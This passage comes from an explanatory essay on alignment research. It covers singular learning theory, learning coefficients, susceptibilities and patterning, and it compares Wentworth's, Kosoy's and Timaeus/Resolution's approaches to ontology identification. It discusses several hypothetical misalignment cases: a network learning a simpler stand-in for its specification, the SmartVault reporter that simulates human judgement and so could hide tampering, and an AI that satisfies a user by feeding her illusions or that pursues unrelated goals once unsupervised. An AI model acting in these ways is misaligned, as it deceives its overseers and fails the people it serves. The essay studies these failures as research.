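λ = −lim log₂ [volume(ε/2) / volume(ε)].

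In the tiny network, the set is a thin strip along the curve. The loss rises with the square of the distance from the curve, so halving ε narrows the strip by a factor of √2. That takes half a bit, so λ = ½. In a regular model with two parameters, the set is a small ellipse around one point, and halving ε halves its area, so λ = 1. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2. A singular model can have a much lower λ, because a direction in which the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance adds ¼, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

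A network can have many good solutions, and the local learning coefficient measures the volume around one of them. A low value means that many changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect this number to data compression by proving that there is a two-part code whose excess length depends on it. This kind of simplicity is related to the short descriptions in Kosoy's measure of agency, but it concerns how precisely one must specify the weights rather than the length of the shortest program.

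### Accuracy against simplicity

Watanabe's results concern a Bayesian learner, which gives a probability to every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. To compare two solutions, we compare the total probability of the region around each. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its unnormalized probability, so a region with lower free energy is more probable. When there are many training examples,

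F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here n is the number of examples, L is the average loss per example for the best parameters in the region, λ is the local learning coefficient there, and the logarithm is natural. The first term is the total loss on the data. The second is a penalty for complexity, which arises because, after n examples, only parameters within about 1/n of the lowest loss still fit well. Their volume is roughly n^−λ, whose negative logarithm is λ log n. The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly, such as multiples of log log n.

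If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower learning coefficient is more probable. If their losses differ, the more probable solution can change as data accumulate. Suppose a simple solution has a learning coefficient 10 lower than an accurate one, but its loss is 0.001 higher per example. Its extra loss totals 0.001n, and its advantage in simplicity is 10 log n. These are equal when n/log n = 10,000, which happens at about 117,000 examples. (The logarithm of 117,000 is about 11.67, so both sides come to about 117.)

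With 10,000 examples, the advantage in simplicity is 92 and the extra loss is only 10, so the simple solution has nearly all the probability. With a million examples, the figures are 138 and 1,000, so the accurate solution has nearly all the probability. The terms left out of the formula would move the crossing point only slightly. If they favoured one solution by 5, the crossing point would shift by about 5,500 examples.

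### A simpler stand-in for the intended solution

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that this trade-off could endanger alignment. Developers might turn thousands of pages specifying how an AI system should behave into training data. Even if only the intended behaviour fits the data perfectly, a rule that follows the specification in most cases but ignores its finer distinctions could have a much lower learning coefficient. With limited data, the Bayesian learner would then give this simpler rule more probability than the intended behaviour.

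Here more data would eventually favour the intended solution, though the developers may stop training before then. By contrast, no amount of data could distinguish the coin from the urn. The formula also applies to the two reporters for the SmartVault. If the direct translator and the human simulator had the same loss, the one with the lower learning coefficient would be more probable, but nobody knows which one that is.

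A simpler solution is sometimes preferable. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a study by Liam Carroll and others in which small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, were trained to solve linear regression problems from examples in the input. The transformers first approached a solution that generalises, then later settled on one that memorises. The generalising solution was simpler, as indicated by its lower estimated learning coefficient, and most people would prefer it. How dangerous a simpler solution is for alignment depends on which distinctions it ignores.

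Developers, however, train large networks by stochastic gradient descent rather than Bayesian inference. This method starts from one random setting of the weights and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the loss on a small batch of data. It might never reach the solution that a Bayesian learner would consider most probable. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call the match between stochastic gradient descent and Bayesian learning a hypothesis, though they cite some theoretical and experimental support for it.

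Carroll's transformers offer further support, since during training they reached the two solutions in the order that the formula predicts as data accumulate. But a training step isn't equivalent to an extra example for a Bayesian learner, and nobody has a general way to convert one into the other. So we can't use the figure of 117,000 examples to predict when, or whether, a real network would stop using a stand-in.

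### From patterns in data to parts of a network

Timaeus researchers propose a correspondence between four kinds of structure: the patterns in the data, the shape of the loss landscape (the loss as a function of the weights), the stages of learning, and the internal structure of the trained network.

Repeated phrases are a good example. If "the cat" has already appeared in a text, "cat" is more likely to follow the next "the". A network can therefore lower its loss by copying from earlier in the text, so the repetition affects the loss landscape. Training moves the network's weights towards settings that do this copying. The result is an induction circuit, made up of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. Heads in one layer help locate the earlier "the", and heads in a later layer copy the word that followed it.

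The free energy formula covers only the part of this chain from the data and the loss landscape to the solutions a Bayesian learner would find. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues rely on experiments for the rest. In deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps of ordinary networks, training learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Small language models first learn which tokens (words or pieces of words) tend to follow each other, then longer sequences, and later induction and nested parentheses.

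These results make the correspondence plausible for simple systems, but it can't be so exact that the data determine a single structure. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues emphasise that two networks can perform equally well on the same training data and still compute their answers differently, which is why they want to look inside networks instead of relying on tests of behaviour.

### Reading stages from the learning coefficient

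Nobody can directly measure a volume in a space with millions of dimensions. Researchers instead estimate the local learning coefficient by sampling weights near the trained weights w* and recording how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ × [average of L(w) − L(w*)].

Researchers sample each setting w with a probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − γ‖w − w*‖²/2). Here β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and γ controls how close the samples stay to w*. To draw the samples, they take ordinary training steps and add random noise to each one. If the loss rises quadratically in some direction and γ is small, that direction adds about 1/(2nβ) to the average loss. Multiplying by nβ gives ½, which is the correct contribution to λ.

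Researchers look for stages of development by repeating the estimate on copies of the network saved during training. If the estimate rises while the loss falls, the network has moved to a more complex and more accurate solution. They then check whether its behaviour changed at the same time.

The first results of this kind, in 2023 and 2024, came from very small networks. Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues studied a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads over 50,000 training steps, and identified stages in its learning from the curve of the learning coefficient. They also estimated the coefficient for each head separately, which helped distinguish heads with different roles.

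In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran a much larger test. They studied how Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model with 154 public checkpoints, predicts the next closing bracket in a nested string. They first identified 26 of the model's 144 components as the circuit for this task by removing or altering components and observing the effect. They didn't use the loss landscape for this step, so they could compare the two methods fairly.

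At the end of training, the components whose removal had the largest effect also tended to have the highest learning coefficients, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 when Ji and colleagues used brackets in natural text, for which they hadn't identified the circuit.

The results across training were also mixed. Changes in the curvature of the loss around a component had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in that component's causal effect. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when Ji and colleagues replaced the component's own effect with the median effect across the model, so most of the agreement came from a trend that all the components shared. A second measure matched the effects of individual components much better. It measures how much the predictions change when a component's output grows slightly. The better match is less surprising, because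 scaling a component's output is a small version of removing it.

Ji and colleagues also found that, under standard settings, the sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the network's immediate surroundings. A stronger pull towards w* kept the predictions the same, but then the estimate reflected little except the pull. When they restricted the samples to a region where the predictions barely changed, ordinary curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate. The number of constrained directions also kept growing as they measured more finely, with no natural stopping point. These results don't contradict Watanabe's theorems, but they suggest that published values for large networks depend heavily on the sampling settings.

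Pythia-1B learned to match brackets gradually and reached only about 60% accuracy, so no sharp transition showed when the circuit appeared. Researchers can still estimate the learning coefficient at any checkpoint, but a method for finding distinct stages is less useful when a skill develops without them.

Even before training, a simple linear formula applied to the network's activity could recover how deeply the brackets were nested, explaining 86% of the variation. The distance back to the last unmatched opening bracket became recoverable only through training, which raised the variation explained from 3% to 68%. Being able to read a quantity from a network's activity therefore doesn't show that the network learned it, let alone that it uses it.

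### Susceptibilities

A learning coefficient can show that a component became more complex, but not what it learned to do. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025) introduced a more specific measure, susceptibility, which is how a component would respond if the training data contained slightly more of some pattern. The term comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how strongly a material becomes magnetized in a magnetic field.

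For a component C, let φ_C be the rise in overall loss when we vary only the weights in C. The susceptibility of C to a token y in a context x is

χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L],

where ℓ_xy is the loss on that token, L is the overall loss, and the covariance is over weights sampled near the trained network. Researchers don't have to retrain the network to compute this. If the token became more common, settings that predict it badly would become less probable, and the existing samples show what effect that would have.

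Suppose an attention head has two equally likely settings. In the first, φ_C is 0.1 and the loss on the token is 1 above the overall loss. In the second, φ_C is 0.3 and the loss on the token is 2 above the overall loss. The average product is 0.35 and the product of the averages is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30, so the covariance is 0.05 and the susceptibility is −0.05. More examples of this token would make the second setting less probable, so the average φ_C would fall.

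Repeating this for every head gives a list of numbers for each token in its context. In the 3-million-parameter model, the second-strongest pattern of variation in these lists linked repeated phrases in the data to a contrast between the induction circuit and the rest of the model. Another 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues followed the lists through training. In a plot, they noticed a group of tokens, which they called the spacing fin, arranged by how many spaces came before them.

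Researchers have since applied the method to other systems. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) computes susceptibilities for small automata with known states and rules, so one can compare the measurements with the true structure. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) extends the method beyond language.

A susceptibility is a prediction about a Bayesian learner, not an observation of what happens when training continues on different data. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that the framework doesn't test whether the response is reproducible. Researchers can address part of this criticism by changing the data and retraining several networks, as Wang and Murfet did in the experiments described below.

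### Clusters and their labels

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They took 780,000 tokens with their contexts from 13 kinds of text, including code, legal documents and scientific papers. They connected each token to those with the most similar lists of susceptibilities and found 510 clusters, groups with many connections between their members and few to other tokens.

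The clusters often reflect a token's role and not just its spelling. Asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark italics are in different clusters. One cluster groups the letters h, u, y, o and w when they follow a multiplication sign, and another groups "will", "must", "should" and "would" when they follow a subject.

Gordon and colleagues have a theory of why this happens. They describe the data as a combination of patterns, each linking certain contexts with certain continuations, and prove that a token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the network's responses to these patterns. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, and therefore similar susceptibilities. Tokens can also cluster together because the network doesn't respond to the pattern that distinguishes them. The theory explains how clusters could form, but nobody can compute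 the true patterns of natural text to check which one accounts for a given cluster.

In this agenda, an internal concept is either a component that responds to certain data or a cluster of inputs to which the components respond similarly. Researchers label it only after finding it. Gordon and colleagues had a large language model, Claude Opus 4.5, propose a description of each cluster, and people reviewed the descriptions. They also examined 30 random clusters more closely, and in most of them a single theme fitted more than 90% of the examples.

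Ontology identification happens at this labelling step, and the mathematics of susceptibilities doesn't help there. The cluster of single letters might correspond to "names of variables" or to "letters after a multiplication sign", and both labels fit the examples, as in Quine's "gavagai" problem. Researchers can test new inputs and see which cluster the responses resemble, but they still have to think of inputs on which the two labels differ.

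A cluster may not be a concept, because its boundaries depend on the settings of the search and the method puts each token in at most one cluster even when several patterns explain it. Gordon and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the clusters are more than an artifact. First, they compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, a separate technique that breaks a network's activity into parts that people can often interpret, and found a match for 259 of the 510 clusters. The features came from a different model, with 70 million parameters, and Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate. Second, the clusters stayed fairly well separated when they recomputed the susceptibilities in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas random groups of tokens did not.

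This is good evidence that the clusters reflect real patterns in text that several models respond to, but weaker evidence that they are the units a model reasons with. Most of the patterns involve grammar, punctuation, code or mathematical notation rather than concepts such as "diamond" or "person". Searching the larger models directly also found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, possibly because sampling is harder in larger networks or because clusters are less distinct in a model that responds to more patterns.

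### Choosing data to produce a structure

If researchers know how a network's structure responds to data, they can try to work backwards from the structure they want to the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. They collect the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, so that a small change dh in the data changes the structural measurements by dμ = χ dh, up to a constant. For a desired change dμ, they choose

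dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix. This gives the smallest change to the data that should have the desired effect, provided that the effect is achievable and the change is small enough for the linear formula to hold.

They first tried to control the induction circuit in the small language model. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely associated with the circuit, then multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 during training, with four models for each multiplier. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a multiplier of 4, they formed sooner, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two. The experiment shows that susceptibilities can automatically find the tokens that induction helps predict, though it isn't surprising that a network fails to learn induction when those tokens are left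 out of the loss.

The other experiment is closer to ontology identification, because two different concepts fit the same training data. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to decide whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. They left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but was incorrectly nested, such as "))((". A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting. To find out which rule a network had learned, they tested it on the omitted strings. A network that checks nesting rejects nearly all of them, while one that counts accepts nearly all of them.

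Wang and Murfet computed susceptibilities for 30 networks, some closer to one rule and some closer to the other, and looked for training examples that affected the learning coefficients of the two solutions differently. They found two types. "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested apart from two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two extra parentheses of one kind, and through most of the string there have been more closing parentheses than opening ones. Both rules reject both types, so adding more of them gives a network no direct evidence for either rule.

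They then trained 100 networks on each version of the data. Networks trained on the original data rejected an average of 31% of the missing strings. With extra almost-nested strings, the average fell to 0.4%, and all 100 networks learned to count. With extra almost-equal strings, it rose to 50%, as more networks learned to check nesting.

As predicted, the almost-nested strings raised the learning coefficient of the nesting solution and left that of the counting solution nearly unchanged. Wang and Murfet expected the almost-equal strings to raise the counting solution's coefficient, but these strings lowered both coefficients, the nesting solution's by more. Training still shifted in the desired direction, though not for the reason they expected. They suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for the linear formula.

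These results support the idea that free energy is a useful guide to ordinary training, since Wang and Murfet trained the networks by gradient descent rather than Bayesian sampling. They also show that one can influence which of two concepts a network learns without labelling any cases on which the concepts disagree. But Wang and Murfet had earlier needed such cases to find out which rule each network used. In the SmartVault, people can't recognise such cases, so using patterning to favour the direct translator over the human simulator would require another way to identify an example of each.

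Wang and Murfet had moved from Timaeus to a new organisation called Resolution by the time they and Donoway published *Patterning in Practice* (2026). The paper applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers so that developers can train the chatbot to give better ones. These models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers, even when the content is worse.

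Wang and colleagues defined this bias using RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a model must choose between a better and a worse answer. The longer or more elaborately formatted answer is the worse one in the Hard comparisons and the better one in the Easy comparisons. They measured how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the losses on these comparisons. They then calculated weights for the pairs that should lower the loss on the Hard comparisons and raise it on the Easy ones, and retrained the model with these weights. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the pairs that received negative weights, about 5% of the total.

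Accuracy on the Hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five training runs. Accuracy on the Easy ones fell by almost the same amount, from 87.6% to 73.6%, so overall accuracy barely changed. This was roughly what Wang and colleagues had aimed for, since a model that relies less on style should lose its advantage when style favours the right answer. The weights also worked for models of 2 billion and 27 billion parameters from the same family, without any new measurements. However, the researchers used the same benchmark to define the target and to measure success, and they tried several targets before choosing this one.

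As a side effect, the intervention cut accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on Easy comparisons about sensitive questions that the chatbot should answer. A full answer is usually longer than a refusal, so correcting against length can favour refusals. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with another experiment.

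People supplied the concept of style bias by choosing the benchmark, but the weights didn't match that concept exactly. They tended to be lower when the preferred answer was longer. The benchmark tests for both length and formatting, but when Wang and colleagues compared answers of similar length, formatting had almost no connection with the weights. Yet weights based on length alone performed far worse. The method had found a direction in the data that changed the model roughly as intended, but neither "length" nor "style" describes it exactly.

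## Whether the agendas mean the same problem, and how much each depends on it

All three agendas address the gap between what people want and what a machine represents, but they have different starting points and look for different things. The table lists Kosoy's theory of goals and her protocol for inferring them in separate rows because different work remains on each.

| | Taken as given | What must be found | Where the human side comes from | What counts as success |
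|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstraction | Two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world | Conditions under which one agent's concept is a function of the other's | Concepts people already use, where these are natural latents | Anyone who knows the AI's concepts has little uncertainty about the human one |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | A goal about programs, and hypotheses about physics | Which programs the universe runs under each hypothesis | A goal that somebody writes down | The goal keeps its meaning whatever physics the agent comes to believe |
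| Superimitation | The programs that the universe runs | The user's program, and the utility function that best explains it | The user's program, including choices she will never have to make | The AI pursues the user's goals better than she could, as judged by her own beliefs |
| Developmental interpretability | A network, its training data and its loss | How patterns in the data produce internal structure, and how that structure affects behaviour on new inputs | Labels people give to structures, and tests they choose | Researchers can predict how a network will generalise and choose data to change it |

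### One problem or several

"Ontology identification" can mean preserving a goal when a world model changes, reading what a system has worked out, or translating between agents. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems are about translating between agents. Kosoy and Appel work on preserving a goal by choosing goals that need no new translation when the physics changes. Superimitation fits none of these meanings, since it gets the goal from a person in the first place.

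Of the three agendas, developmental interpretability comes closest to extracting what a system has inferred. But finding a cluster of inputs that a network treats alike falls far short of determining from the network whether the diamond is in the vault. Its researchers also want to know which concept training will produce, a question that arises before the network has a concept to translate.

The three agendas don't share a single problem, because a solution in one mostly wouldn't carry over to the others. Suppose Wentworth had a procedure that found the counterpart of any human concept in any network. Kosoy would still have to work out what the smoker who keeps failing to quit really wants. Murfet could use it to label his clusters reliably, but he still wouldn't know which concept the next training run would produce.

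If Kosoy could infer anyone's utility function perfectly, that would help to build one kind of AI, but nobody could use it to question a network trained in the ordinary way. The two agendas overlap somewhat, because Kosoy's hidden rewards require a map between models, which Wentworth's procedure could supply.

The problems in all three agendas are alike in that the available evidence fits more than one answer. Alice and Bob make the same predictions with different concepts, different utility functions can explain the same behaviour, and two networks can fit the same training data by different rules. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote a warning from Watanabe that even inspecting a network's parameters can't show whether it learned what its designer intended, because a parameter has no unique role. This similarity doesn't mean that one solution would work for all three problems.

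Some researchers doubt that the general problem is worth thinking about. They compare it to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem, and to Rice's theorem, which rules out a general test for any interesting property of what programs do. Every working AI system gets around these results somehow, but engineers rarely learn much from studying the theorems. Perhaps training will produce a correct translation by default, or researchers will solve the problem while working on something more concrete.

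Defenders of the concept reply that people stopped worrying about no-free-lunch theorems because they repeatedly saw networks generalise well, and that nobody has comparable evidence about translation. They also say the concept has exposed gaps in actual plans. For example, one could try to learn what people want by modelling their irrationality in great detail and correcting for it. The result would still be a goal stated in human concepts, which somebody would have to translate for the machine. Anyone who could do that translation could ask the machine what it knows and skip most of the modelling.

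The same defenders use the concept to connect several other tasks, such as checking whether an AI is thinking about seizing power or whether a description of a neuron is correct, but they concede that it isn't clearly the best way to approach any of them. This is roughly what we would expect if "ontology identification" names a group of related problems.

### What natural abstraction would lose

An agenda depends on a problem if its route to aligned AI would fail without a solution. Wentworth's agenda depends on ontology identification in this sense. His 2021 plan was to clear up basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that learns human values and pursues them. He later left open what the AI should aim at and concentrated on reading networks' internal concepts. If a capable network contains a general search procedure, one that can look for ways to achieve many goals, researchers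 could find it and direct it at a concept the network already has. That concept might be human values or something more modest, such as what the user meant by an instruction.

If the network lacks the right concept, or researchers can't find it, nobody can give the search procedure a suitable target. The theorems about natural latents would still be true, and they might still help explain how people communicate with each other, but they would no longer offer a way to align an AI.

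Wentworth's plan doesn't need every human concept to have a counterpart in the AI. An AI might represent "happiness" badly and still represent "what the user meant" well enough for that concept to serve as a target. The plan fails only if every acceptable target is missing or impossible to find.

Wentworth thinks a great deal depends on whether the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. In 2024, his best guess about why he was more hopeful than Yudkowsky was that Yudkowsky rejects the hypothesis and expects AI systems to think in fundamentally alien terms, at least where it matters. Wentworth wrote that if he expected the same, he would find Yudkowsky's near-certainty of catastrophe reasonable.

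People who debate this disagreement often imagine an AI that models everything as quantum fields. Its developers train it to predict a philosopher's judgements, which it does perfectly, and then tell it to do whatever he would approve of in situations where he isn't there to ask. "Approval" now has to refer to something in the AI's own model. During training, the AI may have been tracking the philosopher's beliefs, sound waves in one part of the room, or the contents of the computer memory that stored his writings, since any of these would have given the same predictions. If it was tracking the wrong thing, it could pursue a goal unrelated to his opinions once he leaves or someone wipes the memory.

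Critics find this far-fetched. Developers routinely test networks on examples held back from training, and an AI trained to read people's words out of quantum fields should become very good at it. Someone could also stay available to check its work. The reply is that the held-back examples come from the same period as the training data, when the philosopher or his writings were still there to predict, so testing on them can't show what the AI will do afterwards.

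The critics also point out that the story relies on two separate assumptions: that the AI has alien concepts, and that the situations it meets later differ from its training in a way no test can show. An AI with familiar concepts could still learn the wrong one, as the human simulator in the SmartVault does. So even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, people need a way to make training select the right concept or to find it afterwards.

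Even if the hypothesis is false, catastrophe is nearly certain only if people also build AI systems far more capable than themselves and let those systems pursue goals without effective supervision. An AI with alien concepts might still be useful for tasks whose results people can check. Wentworth's plan needs shared concepts, but showing that every plan does takes further assumptions.

### One of Kosoy's five problems

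*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* organises Kosoy's foundational research around five problems with AIXI. The third, which she calls value ontology, is the closest to ontology identification. It concerns how an agent can have goals about things it doesn't observe.

The first problem is computing power. No computer can run AIXI, and the efficient learning algorithms that researchers know how to analyse generally assume that the agent can recover from every mistake. Without that assumption, finding a nearly optimal plan can take an impractical amount of computation, even when the agent considers only a few simple hypotheses.

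The second is to prove that an agent will do well in the universe it actually inhabits, not just on average over the universes it considers possible. Kosoy takes human evolution as a hint that such stronger guarantees exist, since evolution selected humans for tasks such as gathering berries and running away from lions, yet their descendants can write code and design rockets.

The fourth is that AIXI gives itself a special place in the universe, which is why it needs bridge rules. The fifth is to find a theory for identifying which systems are agents and what they want, and her measure of agency is meant as a first step.

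Kosoy's plan calls for fairly good solutions to all five problems, and perhaps to others that emerge. She doesn't rank value ontology above the other four. Her two possible answers to the third problem are hidden rewards and goals about computations.

Much of the programme would remain even if nobody could solve value ontology. Researchers could still study how agents learn with limited computing power, what they can learn when the truth lies outside their hypotheses, and how several agents interact. Kosoy says superimitation isn't the main motivation for her agenda and that the case for a general theory of agents is much stronger. She expects the theory to help people analyse other protocols, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

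Another of her arguments implies that the agenda depends more heavily on the problem. She holds that every fundamental question about intelligent agents matters for alignment. If nobody understands some aspect of agency, an AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, dangerous AI systems. An AI that has it is probably unaligned, because few possible AIs are aligned and designers who leave out anything significant are unlikely to build one of them. Value ontology is such an aspect, since people seem to care about many things they never observe.

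But this argument applies equally to all five problems, so it gives no reason to single out ontology identification as the bottleneck. It also seems too strong. An unexplained feature of how an AI forms its goals could easily be disastrous, but an unexplained feature of how it divides its computing time is less clearly dangerous. Kosoy's argument is convincing only for aspects of agency that affect what the AI pursues or believes.

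Superimitation depends on value ontology in a more specific way. Designers can help the AI outperform the user by giving it more sensors and more possible actions. But if the user's goal is defined over her own observations and the designers translate it into the AI's observations, the AI might satisfy the goal by giving itself the apparent experience of a person enjoying herself, instead of helping the user enjoy herself.

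In another arrangement, the AI acts alongside the user and aims for the observations she would like to have, so it could succeed by showing her pleasant illusions. Kosoy hopes that a solution to value ontology would remove both faults, because the goal could then refer to what happens in the world, not just to what somebody observes.

So superimitation needs a way for goals to refer to the world, but it doesn't need anyone to find "diamond" in the AI's model. If nobody could ever translate individual concepts between a person and a machine, Wentworth's plan would fail, but Kosoy's might still work, provided that the AI could find the user and infer her utility function. A translation problem could return, however, if the user values her experiences from her own point of view.

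### Generalisation first in developmental interpretability

Researchers set out the developmental interpretability agenda in 2023 and built it around phase transitions, which are sudden changes in a network's structure during training. They hoped to detect these changes and tell evaluators when and where to look. In the best case, they would prevent a network from forming misaligned values, or stop training when it began to. One early reservation was that this focus was too narrow, because singular learning theory might help explain how networks generalise whether or not training has sudden stages, and generalisation seemed more important.

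By 2025, generalisation had become central to developmental interpretability. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment requires understanding how data shapes a network's structure and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. They point out that most current alignment methods, such as training on human ratings or examples of good behaviour, work by changing the data, so developers are in effect programming the network indirectly, without knowing what program will result. They want researchers to learn to interpret a network's structure and then to shape it deliberately, which is the aim of patterning.

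Even if nobody could ever match these structures to human concepts, researchers could still measure when a network's structure changes. They could also choose data that makes one solution more likely than another, as long as people can tell from a network's behaviour which solution is better. People can do that for strings of parentheses but not for the SmartVault.

Most of the science of developmental interpretability doesn't depend on ontology identification, but its use for alignment does wherever people can't judge a network's behaviour for themselves. To prevent misaligned values from forming, people need some way to recognise them, either in the network's structure or in its behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue only that people need to understand generalisation, but to use that understanding, someone also has to say which way of generalising is right.

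They raise two objections themselves. One is that experience may be enough, since machine learning has come this far with very little theory. They answer that tinkering also produced the first steam engines, but people died in accidents as engineers raised pressures and temperatures, and making engines safe came to require thermodynamics.

This precedent supports having a theory, but it offers little evidence about translation. Engineers learned new concepts from thermodynamics and stated their safety rules in those terms, rather than looking inside a boiler for counterparts of the words they already used. People might likewise learn some of a network's concepts and decide what they want in those terms, which would avoid part of the translation problem. This would be harder if the concepts were too numerous or too strange for anyone to learn.

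The other objection is that the necessary understanding may be out of reach. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that this is quite plausible, but reply that techniques such as sparse autoencoders have already found a lot of interpretable structure in large language models, and that science has often overcome barriers that looked impassable. Arthur Eddington wrote in 1926 that the inside of a star seemed less accessible than any other region of the universe, yet physicists were learning about it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, will add a difficulty, because the system helps to produce the data that shapes it.

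In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute announced Sequent, a new organisation meant to bring scale and automation to alignment research (Irving, Alex HT and colleagues, *Sequent*). They soon renamed it Resolution because a startup was already called Sequent (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, it merged with Timaeus within its first couple of months and was approaching 30 staff.

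Generalisation remained the top priority after the launch. Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that an AI that behaves well in training and tests will also behave well in situations people can't easily control. But singular learning theory is now one of several approaches, which also include game theory and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check unaided).

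Developmental interpretability's founders say that singular learning theory might supply "the knobs" but not their settings. It could show when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour, but not what that behaviour should be. They hope that scalable oversight will help provide the settings, so the approach still needs human judgement. The difficulty therefore remains, because a supervisor who can't tell whether the diamond is safe or the camera has been tampered with will choose the wrong setting.

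Resolution doesn't list ontology identification among its areas of interest. The closest is heuristic arguments, which includes understanding mechanistically what models know. Resolution's founders say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so they want to pursue many at once, and they have the money to do it. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. If ontology identification proved insoluble, Wentworth would be set back more than Resolution, because he would lose the main route in his plan and Resolution would lose only some of its options.

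### How far a few labels could reach

In these tests, researchers either can or can't do ontology identification. A more general argument is about what would follow if an automatic method could do it even slightly, starting from a few human labels.

Suppose a method builds reporters for the SmartVault from a predictor and a set of easy cases, in which people can say for certain whether the diamond is still there. The reporter must never answer yes when the diamond is gone, although it may answer no when the diamond is there. It must also answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

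Since every yes is reliable, people can add the new case to the easy set, train another predictor and run the method again to get at least one more yes. If they can always find a predictor whose internal computation makes the next step possible, the process continues until it has found every case in which the diamond is there. The combined reporters then correctly answer no in all other cases. A guaranteed ability to generalise by one case would therefore seem to be enough to answer the question in every case.

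This is certain only if the number of cases is finite. With infinitely many, each round might add less than the one before. If the easy set starts at 20% of all cases and successive rounds add 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, it will never pass 40%. Proponents of the argument acknowledge they haven't shown that the process would cover every case.

Their main point is that such a method would need information the labels don't contain. Suppose a robot surgeon turned somebody's dog into its mirror image, down to the last molecule. This change wouldn't harm a diamond, but the dog would starve because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. Every organ would look healthy, so an owner who had never heard of left-handed and right-handed molecules would see nothing wrong.

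A method that extends "healthy" or "safe" to unfamiliar cases therefore has to treat the dog and the diamond differently, depending on what people value in each, but the labels only cover factual questions about easy cases. The method could give no answer when a case is too strange, but it would then have to classify mirroring a dog as too strange and rotating it as not. Proponents conclude that no automatic method can meet both requirements using only a limited set of easy cases, though they have no formal proof. They don't claim that interpretability is impossible in general, since people could still study a network piece by piece and decide how to extend their own concepts.

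One reply is that a reporter doesn't have to settle every case. It could answer "ambiguous", and an AI could choose plans whose outcomes are clear. For example, one can make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano without deciding whether every possible arrangement of molecules is a person.

Another reply is that the argument assumes too much. It starts from questions with objective answers and sets ambiguous cases aside, but its conclusion is about cases where the question's meaning is unclear. It also assumes that people can find a suitable predictor for every larger set of cases. That assumption gets stronger as the cases get harder, so it isn't surprising that it leads to a strange conclusion. In practice, the process might stop at a smaller set, such as the cases that follow logically from the ones people labelled.

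These replies show that the argument doesn't establish an impossibility. It doesn't rule out a method that answers many clear cases and no others, which would be very useful. But the dog is still a problem for the first reply, because its owner wouldn't call the case ambiguous. He would say the dog was healthy, and a reporter that had learned from people like him might give the same answer.

The argument matters most for methods that learn a concept from a few labelled examples and must then apply it where people can't check the result. Examples include training a reporter on easy cases and labelling a network's clusters, if anyone relies on the labels for safety. Superimitation can draw on more information than labelled examples, because the user's program also determines what she would choose after learning about molecules and their mirror images.

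Natural abstraction relies on the world to supply the boundary of a concept. But the mirrored dog is like the disease that turned out to be two, because properties that used to go together have separated. The dog has sound organs but cannot live on dog food, so its owner has to decide what he meant by "healthy".

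## Evidence on whether minds and networks share concepts

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, networks trained separately on different kinds of data should learn similar concepts, and these should resemble human concepts. Researchers can partly test this on existing networks.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known evidence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024), which proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training data and objectives. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same event, so a network trained on images and one trained on text should come to represent the event in the same way.

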